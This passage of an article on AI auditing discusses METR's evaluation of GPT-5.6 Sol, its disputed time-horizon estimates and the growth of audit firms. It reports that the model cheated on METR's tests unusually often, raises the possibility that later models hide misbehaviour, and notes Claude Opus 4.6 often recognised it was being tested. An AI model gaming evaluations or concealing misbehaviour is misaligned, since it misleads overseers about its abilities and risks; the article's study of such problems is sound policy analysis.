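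AI can do some of the work of an audit, and METR's investigators needed it to get through the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. It was also one of the models under investigation. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that its investigators would have noticed. Auditors who rely on AI should at least use a model from a different company and check a sample of its work by hand.

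### One model, three results

More auditors won't help much if they can't agree on what to measure. METR mainly measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and its measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

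| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If a law had banned the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours, the choice of method would have determined whether OpenAI could release this one. METR considers none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends far more on expert judgement than an accountant's check of an invoice does.

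Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. An auditor can't determine whether it has by testing the model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In early 2026 Apollo gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

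Audit results also go out of date quickly. METR published evaluations of new OpenAI models in February, April, August and November 2025, so a yearly report would have described an old model for most of that year. Testing every such release would take about four times as many auditors, or 64 in the earlier example. Auditors could save effort by checking once a year what changes slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, and rerunning automated tests after each change to the model.

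### Will demand create the profession?

Supporters reply that no country trains auditors before anyone has to hire them. American accountants lacked many of the rules they have now when Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s. Experience with the newer laws supports this argument. AI Audits USA, a website about the New York law, cites a 2025 study that found three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, had produced more than half of the published audits. In Europe, 19 platforms had found auditors in time for the DSA's first deadline.

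Auditors entered the market quickly in both New York and Europe, but they mostly learned to do the work that the law created demand for. In New York they calculated a ratio with no pass mark, and in Europe they often reviewed the company's own processes. If developers in Illinois need only a report on whether they followed their plans, audit firms will become good at writing those reports and may have little reason to develop better tests for biological weapons risks. Legislators who want such tests will have to require them, or pay researchers to create them first.

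New firms also need time to form. Illinois has left them about a year, but the companies that signed the White House accord will have to choose from the firms that already exist.
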